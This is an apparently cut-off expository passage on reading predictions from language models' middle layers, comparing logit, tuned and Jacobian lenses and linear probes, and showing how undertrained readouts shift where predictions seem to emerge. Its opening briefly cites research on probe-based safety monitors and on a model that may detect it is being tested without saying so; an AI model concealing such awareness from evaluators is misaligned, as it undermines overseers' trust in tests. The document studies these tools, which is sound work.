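# Undertrained probes and the limits of reading predictions from a model's middle layers

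## Reading a model's prediction from a middle layer

A large language model predicts each next word by passing text through a stack of layers, each of which changes the model's internal vectors a little. To study the intermediate steps, researchers take the vectors from a middle layer and decode them, either into words (the most likely next word at this layer is "Paris") or into the answer to a question of their own (is this passage in Spanish?). They use the results to make claims about depth, such as that easy words are settled in early layers, that a fact appears around layer 20, or that the first half of the network holds no trace of some property. These claims depend on the decoder as well as the model. If researchers haven't fitted the decoder to the layer, or have fitted it on too little data, a prediction or property can appear several layers late or not at all, and they can't tell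 from the plot that the decoder is the cause.

Safety work relies on such decoders. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) addresses the need to monitor every input and output of a deployed model in real time, using small classifiers on the model's internal activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies similar tools to a model that may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. In that paper, two ways of scoring the same decoder at the same point in the text gave medians of 0.53 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

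### Layers, residual stream, unembedding

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every token position it keeps one vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The layers work by adding to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

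`h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)`

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that layer computes. Part of each layer, the attention part, brings in information from earlier positions in the text; the rest works on each position separately. At the bottom of the stack the vector holds little more than the identity of its own token.

Two fixed steps follow the last layer. A final normalisation rescales the vector so that its overall length no longer matters. Then a matrix W_U, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 48 layers. Its residual stream has 1,600 numbers and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so W_U has about 80 million entries.

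### Four readouts

A readout is any decoder that takes the residual stream at a middle layer and returns something a person can read. Most of the literature on depth uses four kinds. In the table, h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and each layer has its own A, b, J and W.

| Readout | Formula | What the fit uses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | `softmax(W_U norm(h))` | nothing |
| Tuned lens | `softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))` | the model's own final output distribution |
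| Jacobian lens | `softmax(W_U norm(J h))` | average derivatives of the final layer with respect to this one |
| Linear probe | `softmax(W h + b)` | labels that a researcher supplies |

The logit lens was the first of the three methods that produce words. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) pointed out that the last two steps of GPT-2 accept any vector of the right length, so one can feed them the vector from layer 12 or layer 33 and see which words come out. The words often made sense. When the text was cut off after "aut" in the phrase "an autoregressive language model", the top guess was "oreceptor" in the earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. In terms of the update equation, the model's real output comes from adding everything the later layers contribute to h and unembedding the result, and the logit lens sets the sum of those later contributions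 to zero.

nostalgebraist gave two reasons why reading predictions from a middle layer might work. A layer that only adds to its input can easily leave most of it unchanged, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. Neither guarantees that it will. In the same post, nostalgebraist described a hypothetical model that makes exactly the same predictions as GPT-2 but rotates the vector at every layer before doing anything else. This model would hold the same information at the same depths, but its middle layers would decode to gibberish.

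When the logit lens does not show a prediction at some layer, it is hard to tell whether the prediction is absent or the lens fails to read it, as one of the post's own examples shows. Given a text that uses the word "plasma" in one sentence and then sets up the same wording again, GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the logit lens only in the very last layers. The model may retrieve the word that late, or the word may be present much earlier in coordinates that W_U does not fit.

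The tuned lens addresses the second possibility. According to the documentation of FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software, the representation may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore train a matrix A and an offset b for each layer to map its vector into the final layer's coordinates. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over the vocabulary, where p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The training target is the model's own output rather than the true next word, because a lens trained on the true word could reach a lower loss by learning things about language that the model itself has not learned. Keeping W_U fixed also leaves fewer parameters to train. For GPT-2's largest version, A has 2.56 million entries,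 while a new unembedding would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues tried training a new unembedding for each layer and found that it needed many more steps and larger batches, and often still predicted worse.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, object that matching the output is the wrong goal if one wants to see the steps that lead to it. Their Jacobian lens is not trained to match a target. A small change to one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ changes every number at the final layer by some amount, at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian, ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ, is the table of these sensitivities, and J is its average over token positions and a thousand ordinary prompts. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a high-ranking token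 is one that the activation tends to make the model more likely to produce, either as the next token or later. "Spider ranks first at layer 22" therefore means something different under the Jacobian lens than under the tuned lens, though both produce a ranked list of tokens.

Linear probes are older than all of these and do not use the model's vocabulary. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, froze trained image classifiers and fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations at each layer, using the correct image classes as labels. They compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. On ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image model, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured, with almost no increases along the way.

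Alain and Bengio note that this result is puzzling, because a layer computes its output from the layer below and so cannot contain information about the image that the layer below lacked. Their explanation is that the class becomes easier for a linear classifier to identify with depth. They compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of it. The dump holds more information, but a person couldn't use it to recognize the lion and escape. A probe's error measures how easily a decoder of that kind can extract information, as does every other measurement in this literature.

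### One prompt, several answers

*J-Space* (2026), a walk-through for general readers, runs a short prompt through Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt begins a sentence about the animal that spins webs and stops after "has". To continue with "eight legs", the model needs somewhere inside it the idea of a spider, which the prompt never names.

With the logit lens, the lower displayed layers yield generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear among the top tokens only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which "legs" and "claws" replace it. The model, prompt and activations are the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the first plot would place the retrieval of the spider concept at least five layers later than someone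 who saw only the second, in a network of 34 layers. This single prompt was chosen as an illustration and doesn't show how large the gap typically is.

The walk-through leaves out the tuned lens, but Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on a similar two-step prompt in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the unstated intermediate step is Mars and the answer is red. They number layers as percentages of depth. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" never ranked first.

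The tuned lens shows that the activations at layer 38 are enough for an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) to guess the answer, "red". Gurnee and colleagues think that the lens picks up early hints about what sort of token is coming and fills in the most likely one. If so, the model itself arrives at "red" much later than layer 38. That interpretation is plausible, but the readouts alone cannot confirm it.

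To use a linear probe on either prompt, somebody would first have to choose "spider" as the concept to look for, collect prompts that imply spiders and prompts that imply other animals, and fit a direction that separates them. Gurnee and colleagues did roughly this for other two-step prompts, taking the average activation over prompts that imply the same intermediate in different ways and subtracting the average over all intermediates. The lenses can reveal a concept that nobody expected, as long as it has a single-token name. A probe can test for concepts without such names, but somebody has to think of them first.

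### From a curve to a layer number

A readout applied at every layer gives a curve, but a claim about depth requires a single number. There are several ways to reduce the curve to one number, and they give different results even when the readout is perfect. For example, the token that an invented eight-layer model finally outputs might have these ranks in a vocabulary readout, from the first layer to the last: 900, 40, 1, 25, 3, 1, 1, 1.

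The emergence layer is the first layer at which the readout meets a stated criterion. In the invented example, it is layer 3 if the criterion is first place. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) use this kind of statistic with the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They find that in two 32-layer models, when the next word is a determiner such as "the", it first takes top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs do so closer to layer 20. In an appendix they also record the last crossing, which is the layer from which the token stays in the top k. For the top ten in the invented example, that is layer 5, since the token drops to 25th place at layer 4.

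Prediction depth is stricter still. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced it for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. At each layer, they classified an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the nearest activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the result of the vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer. Belrose and colleagues adapted the measure to language models as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing, which is 6 in the example. This is the same as the last crossing into first place if the readout agrees with the model at the final layer.

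The gap between 3 and 6 matters because a token can reach the top by chance. Gupta and colleagues report that on multiple-choice questions the top-ranked option in Pythia-6.9B keeps switching in the later layers, with some bias towards A in the middle of the network. When the final answer is A, a first-crossing statistic can therefore record an early arrival that is unrelated to the question. Prediction depth avoids this problem, but a single bad readout near the top of the network resets its count.

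For probes, the curve shows accuracy against layer and is usually summarized by its peak and its onset. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) defines the onset layer as the first where a two-way probe reaches 0.6 accuracy, chance being 0.5, and divides it by the number of layers to get what it calls encoding depth. Because the threshold is so close to chance, the result is sensitive to anything that lowers the probe's accuracy by a few points. Many of these curves are also nearly flat over a long stretch, so noise determines which layer is the peak. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) therefore records both the best layer and the earliest layer that comes close to it, separately for every combination of model, dataset, task, readout and probe type.

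Taking the maximum over many noisy layers also inflates the peak accuracy. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this effect by choosing the best layer on two thirds of the data, testing it on the remaining third, and comparing the result with the plain maximum. The difference was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. This suggests that the peak accuracy is only slightly inflated, but it doesn't show whether the peak would fall at the same layer if the experiment were repeated.

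### Four faults

Papers use "the probe was bad" for at least four different things, which call for different remedies. It helps to split a readout's loss on new data into parts:

`loss = lowest loss any decoder could reach + cost of the restricted family + excess loss`

A decoder's family is the set of decoders the researcher allows, such as all affine maps. The decoder's excess loss is its loss minus the loss of the best decoder in that family at the same layer.

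The logit lens is an untuned readout, so it isn't adjusted for each layer. It is equivalent to a tuned lens with A set to the identity and b set to zero, and the whole gap between it and the best affine map counts as excess loss. Belrose and colleagues start training from this setting, so a tuned lens that stops training too early lies somewhere between the logit lens and the best affine map. On some models, including BLOOM, the logit lens fails almost entirely.

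A probe is undertrained, in the strict sense, if it had too few examples or too few training steps. A linear probe's loss is convex and has no false minima, so a probe that had too few steps only needs more. A probe that had too few examples can reach the minimum of its training loss and still be useless. Given vectors of 1,600 numbers, a linear probe can perfectly separate 100 training examples however they are labeled, barring coincidences. Its training accuracy is then 100 percent at every layer, but its accuracy on new data may be near chance even at a layer that clearly contains the information. The number of labels used in practice varies enormously, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* covers a range from 32 to a million.

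Alain and Bengio told researchers not to worry too much about how close their probes came to the optimum, as long as the measurements helped them understand the model. That seems reasonable for debugging a network, but much less so for comparing layers, because the probes may fall short of the optimum by different amounts at different layers.

**The probe family is too simple.** Suppose a layer stores two independent yes-or-no facts along two directions, and the label is whether they agree. If all four combinations are equally common, the linear probe with the lowest loss gives each label a 50% probability on every input, however many labeled examples it is trained on. A small neural network probe would solve the task easily. Readouts that produce words can also be too simple. The standard Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write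 has no direction of its own.

**The probe is strong enough to learn the task itself.** In this case the loss is low but hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a property that a layer encodes from one that a probe can merely compute from what the layer holds. The first layer, taken over all token positions together, already determines everything the later layers contain, so a decoder of unlimited power would do at least as well there as at any later layer. Even modest probes can use structure that training did not create. Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall from 8 percent to 2 percent through the layers of a small digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing against probes on random representations. Control tasks, in which the labels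 are arbitrary, serve a similar purpose.

Fixing one of these faults can introduce another. A researcher whose linear probe fails may switch to a neural network and see accuracy jump, but be unable to tell whether the layer encoded the property in a form the linear probe couldn't read or the new probe computed it. *Reading Between the Layers* fits both kinds of probe at every layer, which at least shows the difference in their accuracy. Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Accuracy can stay very low through the early layers because the readout is untuned, undertrained or from too simple a family, or because the model has not yet computed the property. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

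## Why a poor readout shifts the layer where a prediction seems to appear

It is natural to picture a network gathering information about its answer as the text moves up through the layers. Taken literally, this is impossible, since the activations at one layer, over all token positions together, determine everything that comes later. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, covers every chain of this kind. If Z is a function of X, and Y is anything one might want to predict, then

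`I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)`

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other. Computing on data can lose information about Y and can never add any. If Y is the grammatical role of a word, the lower layers hold at least as much information about it as the upper ones. If Y is the model's own output distribution, nothing is lost either, because every layer determines it completely.

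The one exception is that a readout normally sees a single position, where information grows at first as attention brings in the rest of the text, but soon reaches its limit. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost all settings of the weights, a transformer gives any two different prompts different final vectors at the last position. Random initialisation has zero probability of picking weights that give two prompts the same vector, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights to such a setting. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, and rounding could break it, so they also searched six real models for these collisions and found none in billions of comparisons. In the GPT-2 and Gemma-3 families they compared the vectors layer by layer, and even the closest pairs were much further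 apart than the distance they counted as a collision.

So even one middle-layer vector can identify the whole prompt, and therefore everything the model will go on to predict, but that doesn't make the prompt easy to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers it from the vectors at all positions of a layer. The algorithm runs the model on candidate first tokens until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. They leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same inversion for final-layer vectors, also says that the recovery has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is in computing it.

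A readout could recover the prompt from layer 1, run the whole model on it, and print the result. The final prediction would then seem to emerge at layer 1 on every prompt. Nobody would accept that as a finding about the model, but the only problem is that the decoder is too powerful. An affine map cannot run the whole model, so affine readouts give curves that rise with depth. These curves measure how much decoders of a certain kind can read at one position. The layer where a prediction seems to emerge therefore always depends on the family of decoders, even when a paper doesn't name one.

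### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Their motivating case is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, yet they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. So they first fix a set V of predictors that the reader may use, the predictive family, and measure uncertainty by the best loss within it:

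`H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V`

`I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)`

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true y after seeing x, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that predictors in the family V can reach without any input. The usable information, or V-information, is how much this lowest loss falls when the predictors can see x. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals the mutual information.

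Take a yes-or-no label, half yes and half no, and let V be the set of linear probes. Without input, the best possible loss is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.9 bits at layer 10 and 0.3 bits at layer 20, usable information has risen from 0.1 to 0.7 bits, while the mutual information, over all positions, has stayed the same or fallen. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which assumes a reader that can compute any function. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing can make existing information more usable without creating new information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes representations that have high mutual information with a label but low usable information, because they encode the label in a highly nonlinear form. In the extreme case, where the label is whether two independent yes-or-no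 facts agree, the mutual information is one bit and a linear probe can use none of it.

Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a family of predictors never raises its best loss. If a researcher defines emergence as the first layer where the best loss falls below some threshold, a larger family puts emergence at the same layer or an earlier one. The logit lens is a member of the tuned lens family, so by this criterion a perfectly fitted tuned lens can't place a prediction later than the logit lens does.

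Usable information is never negative if the family of predictors meets a condition called optional ignorance. For any prediction the family can make, it must contain a predictor that makes that prediction regardless of the input. The tuned lens meets this condition because setting the matrix A to zero leaves a constant output that depends only on the offset. The logit lens doesn't, because it has no setting that ignores the input, so it can do worse than a fixed guess based on token frequencies. When that happens at some layer, we learn that the readout is bad there, but not how much information the layer holds.

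### The dispute over what probing measures

The data-processing inequality caused an early argument among linguists who probe language models. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed that probing a representation R for a property T means estimating the mutual information I(T; R). A probe's expected loss gives a lower bound on that quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore advise researchers to use the best probe they can train, however complex, contrary to the common advice to keep probes simple. On this view, researchers need not worry that a strong probe has merely "learned the task", because learning the task from R is the same as finding the information in R.

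BERT, a Google language model from 2018, gives every sentence its own sequence of vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language and nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward conclusion. They suggest that researchers who prefer simple probes have been interested all along in how easily information can be extracted, rather than how much there is, and that the field should define ease of extraction properly. They remark that nobody had tried to do so, but name Xu and colleagues' work as a possible exception.

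*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) kept the mutual-information formulation but noted that the ideal quantity is intractable and that any actual probe only approximates it. Pimentel and Cotterell, two members of the original team, made a bigger revision in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They argue that the first analysis went wrong by considering only the limit of unlimited data, where a trained representation has no use. They replace the perfect reader with a learner that starts from a prior and has seen N labeled examples, and they measure how much the representation lowers that learner's loss on new cases. Under this measure, processing the input can help the learner, and giving it extra input can hurt. When they tested the labelling of grammatical relations, BERT-type vectors gave a learner with very few examples negative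 information, because it overfitted their many dimensions. As N grows, the measure converges to V-information for the learner's family, or to plain mutual information if the family contains the true distribution.

Pimentel and Cotterell also object that most earlier definitions of ease of extraction, including description-length measures, depend on the size or complexity of the probe. They prefer to ask how much anyone could learn from a fixed set of data, and they call the restriction to linear probes arbitrary.

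If probing measures mutual information, a prediction emerges at the first layer where the position has seen the relevant text, and there is nothing to plot. Anyone who publishes a layer number is therefore already treating probing as a measure of how easily information can be extracted. Choosing between the other two views is harder. On the Bayesian view, a probe trained on 100 labels correctly measures what 100 labels can teach, so if layer 20 looks better than layer 16 with 100 labels, it really is better for that amount of data. That measure is useful to an engineer who has 100 labels and wants to build a monitor, but it is a poor basis for claiming that "the model has worked out the answer by layer 16", because the number of labels collected is not a property of the model. The natural target for that kind of claim is the lowest loss the probe family can achieve, and anything that keeps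 a readout from reaching it is error.

### Splitting the excess loss

A readout can miss its family's best loss because it had too few examples or because its training stopped too soon. Write L for expected loss on new data, w_best for the best weights in the family, w_fit for the weights that minimise the loss on the training examples, and w_run for the weights that the training run actually produced. Then

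`L(w_run) = L(w_best) + [L(w_fit) − L(w_best)] + [L(w_run) − L(w_fit)]`

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the optimisation error. Together they make up the excess loss. Statisticians had long weighed estimation error against approximation error, the extra loss from restricting the family. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added optimisation error, and the three-way split is now standard. *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) organises its methods around it, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a version for neural networks.

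The estimation error is never negative, because no weights do better than w_best, but the optimisation error can be. The weights that fit the training examples most closely have usually fitted some of the noise too, so a run that stops before reaching them may do better on new data. The sum of the two errors is still never negative.

Bottou and Bousquet distinguish small-scale problems, where the trade-off between the family's size and the number of examples dominates, from large-scale ones, where the computation needed for optimisation also matters. Training a linear probe is a small-scale problem. The probe has a few thousand weights, and a laptop can train it to convergence, but each example needs a label, so estimation error is the main concern. Training a tuned lens is a large-scale problem. It can use any text, because the model itself supplies the targets, but the lens has millions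 of weights per layer, and its users have to decide how many training steps to run with the compute they have.

### Too few examples

For a linear probe on a yes-or-no label there is a simple rule for the estimation error. With d weights and n examples, the average excess is about

`excess ≈ d / (2n)` nats

Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, state the classical result that, as n grows, 2n times the excess loss in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d.

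Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic, so the excess loss is half the sum of the squared errors in the weights, each multiplied by the curvature in its direction. The examples determine the weights most precisely in the directions where the curvature is highest. These two effects cancel, so each weight adds 1/(2n) to the excess loss, whatever its direction.

Many current open models keep 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. A probe with 4,096 weights and 10,000 labels should have an excess loss of 4,096/20,000, or about 0.2 nats. Guessing at chance on a balanced two-way label gives a loss of 0.69 nats, so the excess is nearly a third of the gap between chance and perfect prediction. With 100,000 labels, it would be 0.02 nats. A probe for sixteen parts of speech has fifteen times as many weights, and at 10,000 labels the rule gives an excess of 3.1 nats. That is more than the total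 loss from guessing uniformly, a sign that the rule no longer holds.

The rule assumes that the true probabilities follow a logistic function of the activations, that d stays fixed while n grows, and that the fit has no penalty on the weights. Probing studies often don't meet these conditions. If the logistic form is wrong, the excess tends to a different limit, which depends on the data and therefore on the layer.

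Ten thousand examples are also not many for 4,096 weights. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the exact average excess for ordinary least squares, a close relative of the probe. With Gaussian inputs, it is the noise variance times d/(n − d − 1), whereas the large-sample formula uses d/n. For Gaussian noise of known size, the exact formula gives an excess of 0.35 nats and the large-sample formula gives 0.2. With 100,000 examples, the two formulas differ by less than five percent.

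Logistic probes can fail more abruptly. If some linear rule classifies all the training examples correctly, the training loss has no minimum. Scaling up that rule's weights always lowers the loss, and the probe's probabilities move towards 0 and 1. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, worked out when this happens for Gaussian inputs. In large samples, a finite fit almost always exists if d/n is below a critical value and almost never exists if it is above. The critical value is 0.5 for balanced labels unrelated to the inputs, and 0.255 if 90 percent of such labels are the same. It falls towards zero as the labels become more predictable from the inputs. The probe in the example has a ratio of 0.41, so it would be above the critical value for a 90/10 label.

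Chardon and colleagues show that the number of examples required for a finite fit grows in proportion to d times the signal strength, which is roughly how sharply the label depends on the activations. An unpenalised probe is therefore most likely to break down at the layers where the label is easiest to read. There it tends to find the right direction but give it far too much weight. Its accuracy would be good but its loss very high, so two researchers with the same probes could disagree about which layers are best if one plotted accuracy and the other loss. A penalty on large weights keeps the fit finite, but it makes the d/(2n) rule only a rough guide.

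### Too few steps

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a readout, does not reduce all errors at the same rate. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, work this out exactly for a linear fit that starts from zero weights, in the limit of very small steps. If the activations have variance s along some direction, then after training time t the fit has recovered the fraction

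`1 − exp(−t s)`

of its final value along that direction. (Training time is the number of steps times the step size.) Take two directions, one with variance 1 and one with variance 0.01. At t = 2.3, the fit has recovered 90 percent of the first and about 2 percent of the second. The second reaches 90 percent only at t = 230.

Larger steps don't solve this, because the direction with the most variance limits the step size. In Ali and colleagues' least-squares setting, the step size must stay below 1/s_max, where s_max is the largest variance. Recovering 90 percent of a direction with a thousandth of that variance then takes at least 2,300 steps. Such ratios are plausible because residual streams often contain a few dimensions with enormous variance. If the information a probe needs lies along a low-variance direction, a short training run will miss it, even though the loss drops quickly at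 first and then looks almost flat. A probe's logistic loss behaves much like a least-squares loss near its minimum.

Early stopping also does some good along the slow, low-variance directions. The training examples determine the weights least precisely there, so a complete fit picks up the most noise in those directions. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) deliberately uses early stopping for this reason and recommends stopping when the loss on held-out data reaches its minimum. Ali and colleagues also prove that stopping at time t gives an estimation error at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t on squared weights. A badly undertrained probe therefore resembles one with far too strong a penalty, and both miss signals that lie along low-variance directions.

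A probe's starting point also affects where predictions seem to emerge. Belrose and colleagues start their tuned lens from the identity and train every layer for the same 250 steps. The identity is a reasonable starting point, but it suits late layers better than early ones. It is already nearly correct at the top of the network, where the remaining layers add little, and is less accurate further down because the representation drifts with distance from the final layer. If training ends before the affine maps converge, most of the remaining excess loss will therefore be in the early layers, and predictions will seem to emerge later than they should.

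A linear probe that starts from zero weights, by contrast, has an initial loss of 1 bit at every layer when the label is balanced. The gap between the initial loss and the best possible loss is therefore largest at the layers where the best possible loss is lowest. If training closes the same fraction of this gap at every layer, the loss curve is flatter than it would be for fully trained probes, but the layers keep their order. The loss can still first fall below a given threshold at a later layer.

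### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A readout has these losses at three layers of some model, in bits:

| Layer | Best loss in the family | Excess at the start | Loss before training | Loss with a tenth of the excess left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Suppose we say a prediction has emerged once the probe's loss is below 0.7 bits. With fully trained probes, this happens at layer 16. If training stops with a tenth of the excess loss remaining, the loss at layer 16 is 0.8 bits, and the prediction seems to emerge at layer 20 instead. Someone who watched the loss at layer 16 fall from 2.6 to 0.8 bits might well have thought training was finished.

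With a threshold of 1.0 bits, the last tenth makes no difference, and the answer is layer 16 in both cases. How much training the probe needs depends on the layer's margin, which is the distance between the threshold and the layer's best loss. In the first case, layer 16 has a margin of 0.1 bits, so training must remove 95 percent of the initial 2 bits of excess loss before the layer qualifies. In the second case, the margin is 0.4 bits, and removing 80 percent is enough. In general, a layer that should qualify fails to when its excess loss is larger than its margin. The worst choice is a threshold close to a long flat stretch of the curve, because a small excess can then move the crossing by many layers.

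If every layer has the same excess loss, the first layer to fall below a fixed threshold can change, but the order of the layers does not. Adding 0.2 bits to each of the best losses gives 1.4, 0.8 and 0.5. The first layer with a loss below 0.7 is then layer 20 instead of layer 16, but layer 20 is still the best layer. A relative criterion is unaffected, because layer 16 is the first layer within 0.35 bits of the best one both before and after. The d/(2n) rule describes this case, because it gives the same excess for all layers of the same width.

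Excess loss does more harm when it differs between layers. With a tenth of the initial excess left, layer 16 is 0.44 bits behind layer 20, where the true gap is 0.3, so even the relative criterion now picks layer 20. If layer 24 has a slightly worse best loss than layer 20, at 0.33 bits, but a starting excess of only 0.1, it measures 0.34 bits with a tenth of that excess left, against 0.36 for layer 20. The apparent best layer has then moved from 20 to 24, although every readout is 90 percent of the way to its optimum. Two layers swap order whenever the better layer's excess is larger by more than the difference in their best losses. Near the peak of a typical curve the best losses are almost equal, so a small difference in excess is enough to change which layer looks best.

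### The direction of the error

In these examples undertraining moved the threshold crossing to a later layer or left it in place, and never moved it to an earlier one. For expected loss this is a theorem. Pimentel and colleagues write a probe's loss as

`loss = H(T|R) + average D(p‖q)`

where p is the true distribution of the label given the representation, q is the probe's distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. No readout can beat the true uncertainty on average. By definition, none can beat the best in its own family either. So on new data a poor readout overstates the loss at every layer and never understates it, and the first layer below a threshold is either the correct one or a later one.

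The guarantee applies to loss averaged over all possible new data. Loss measured on a small test set may be too high or too low. Training loss makes a property seem to emerge too early, because training picks the weights that minimize that loss. With too few examples, training loss can place the emergence of any property at the bottom layer. "Later" means later than the layer where the best probe in the family would first find the property. A rich family may read an answer from early hints before the model has arrived at it, and undertraining could then accidentally move the estimate closer to the truth.

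The difference between two losses, each too high by an unknown amount, can be wrong in either direction. Pimentel and colleagues saw this when they compared how well BERT's vectors and a simpler set of word vectors called fastText predict parts of speech in eleven languages. The fastText vector can be computed from BERT's, so BERT can't hold less information. Yet BERT beat fastText in only five languages, and in Turkish it came out 0.13 bits behind. They attribute the impossible values to finite training data. Saying that layer 16 holds more than layer 12 is the same kind of comparison, and it is reliable only if both losses are too high by small and similar amounts.

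Ranks and top-1 matches, which most lens studies report, have no such guarantee for a single prompt. Suppose a model finally answers "Paris", but at layer 10 the best affine readout gives "Rome" 45 percent and "Paris" 40 percent. A poor readout that favours "Paris" on every prompt might rank it first at that layer, so the answer would seem to emerge too early. On prompts where the model finally answers "Rome", the same readout would make the answer seem to emerge too late. The poor readout must have a higher average loss than the best one, but rank-based statistics can place the answer earlier or later on each prompt, and their average over prompts depends on which answers are common in the test set.

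Averaging over many prompts restores part of the guarantee. No readout can match the model's top token more often than the best-matching readout in its family. But training minimises loss, and the readout with the lowest loss may not be the one that matches most often, so a half-trained readout can score higher on top-1 agreement than a fully trained one. An emergence layer based on expected loss is an upper limit on the family's true one, apart from test noise. If the emergence layer is instead taken to be the layer where a token first ranks first, it is neither an upper nor a lower limit, unless the researcher has separately shown that the readout doesn't favour that token.

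## Comparing untuned and trained readouts on the same models

On average, an untuned readout can't beat the best-fitted one in its family, but only experiments can show how much worse it is on a real model. The cleanest experiment keeps the model and texts fixed and changes only the readout. Belrose and colleagues ran the original comparison, between the logit lens and the tuned lens, on open models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens predicted the next token better in every case, and on some models the logit lens was useless.

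### Models the logit lens can't read

The logit lens worked better on GPT-2 than on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI, where nostalgebraist found that it recovered little. To fix this, nostalgebraist passed the middle-layer vector through the model's last layer before unembedding it. Belrose and colleagues ran this extended lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, using the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer as the text. Before layer 21, the top tokens made no sense as predictions. The tuned lens gave readable predictions from the same activations. A researcher who saw only the extended lens's results could easily conclude that the first twenty layers contribute nothing to the prediction.

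The logit lens has a different problem on BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers, its top token is often the input token, the word the model has just read, and on BLOOM it often gives that token a very high probability. This is probably because much of each position's starting vector, which identifies the input token, persists through many layers. This failure is easier to miss than gibberish because a real word with high probability looks like a meaningful prediction.

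Keeping the last layer and fitting an affine map seem to fix different problems. On the smallest BLOOM model, Belrose and colleagues tried both lenses with and without the last layer, and the tuned lens had the lower loss either way.

### Marginal bias

Even when its words are plausible, a lens may favour certain tokens on every text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues average the probability that the model's final output gives to each token v over all positions in a dataset, and do the same for the lens at layer ℓ. Call the two averages p̄(v) and q̄_ℓ(v). The marginal bias is the divergence between them:

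`bias(ℓ) = D(p̄‖q̄_ℓ) = Σ p̄(v) log₂(p̄(v)/q̄_ℓ(v))`

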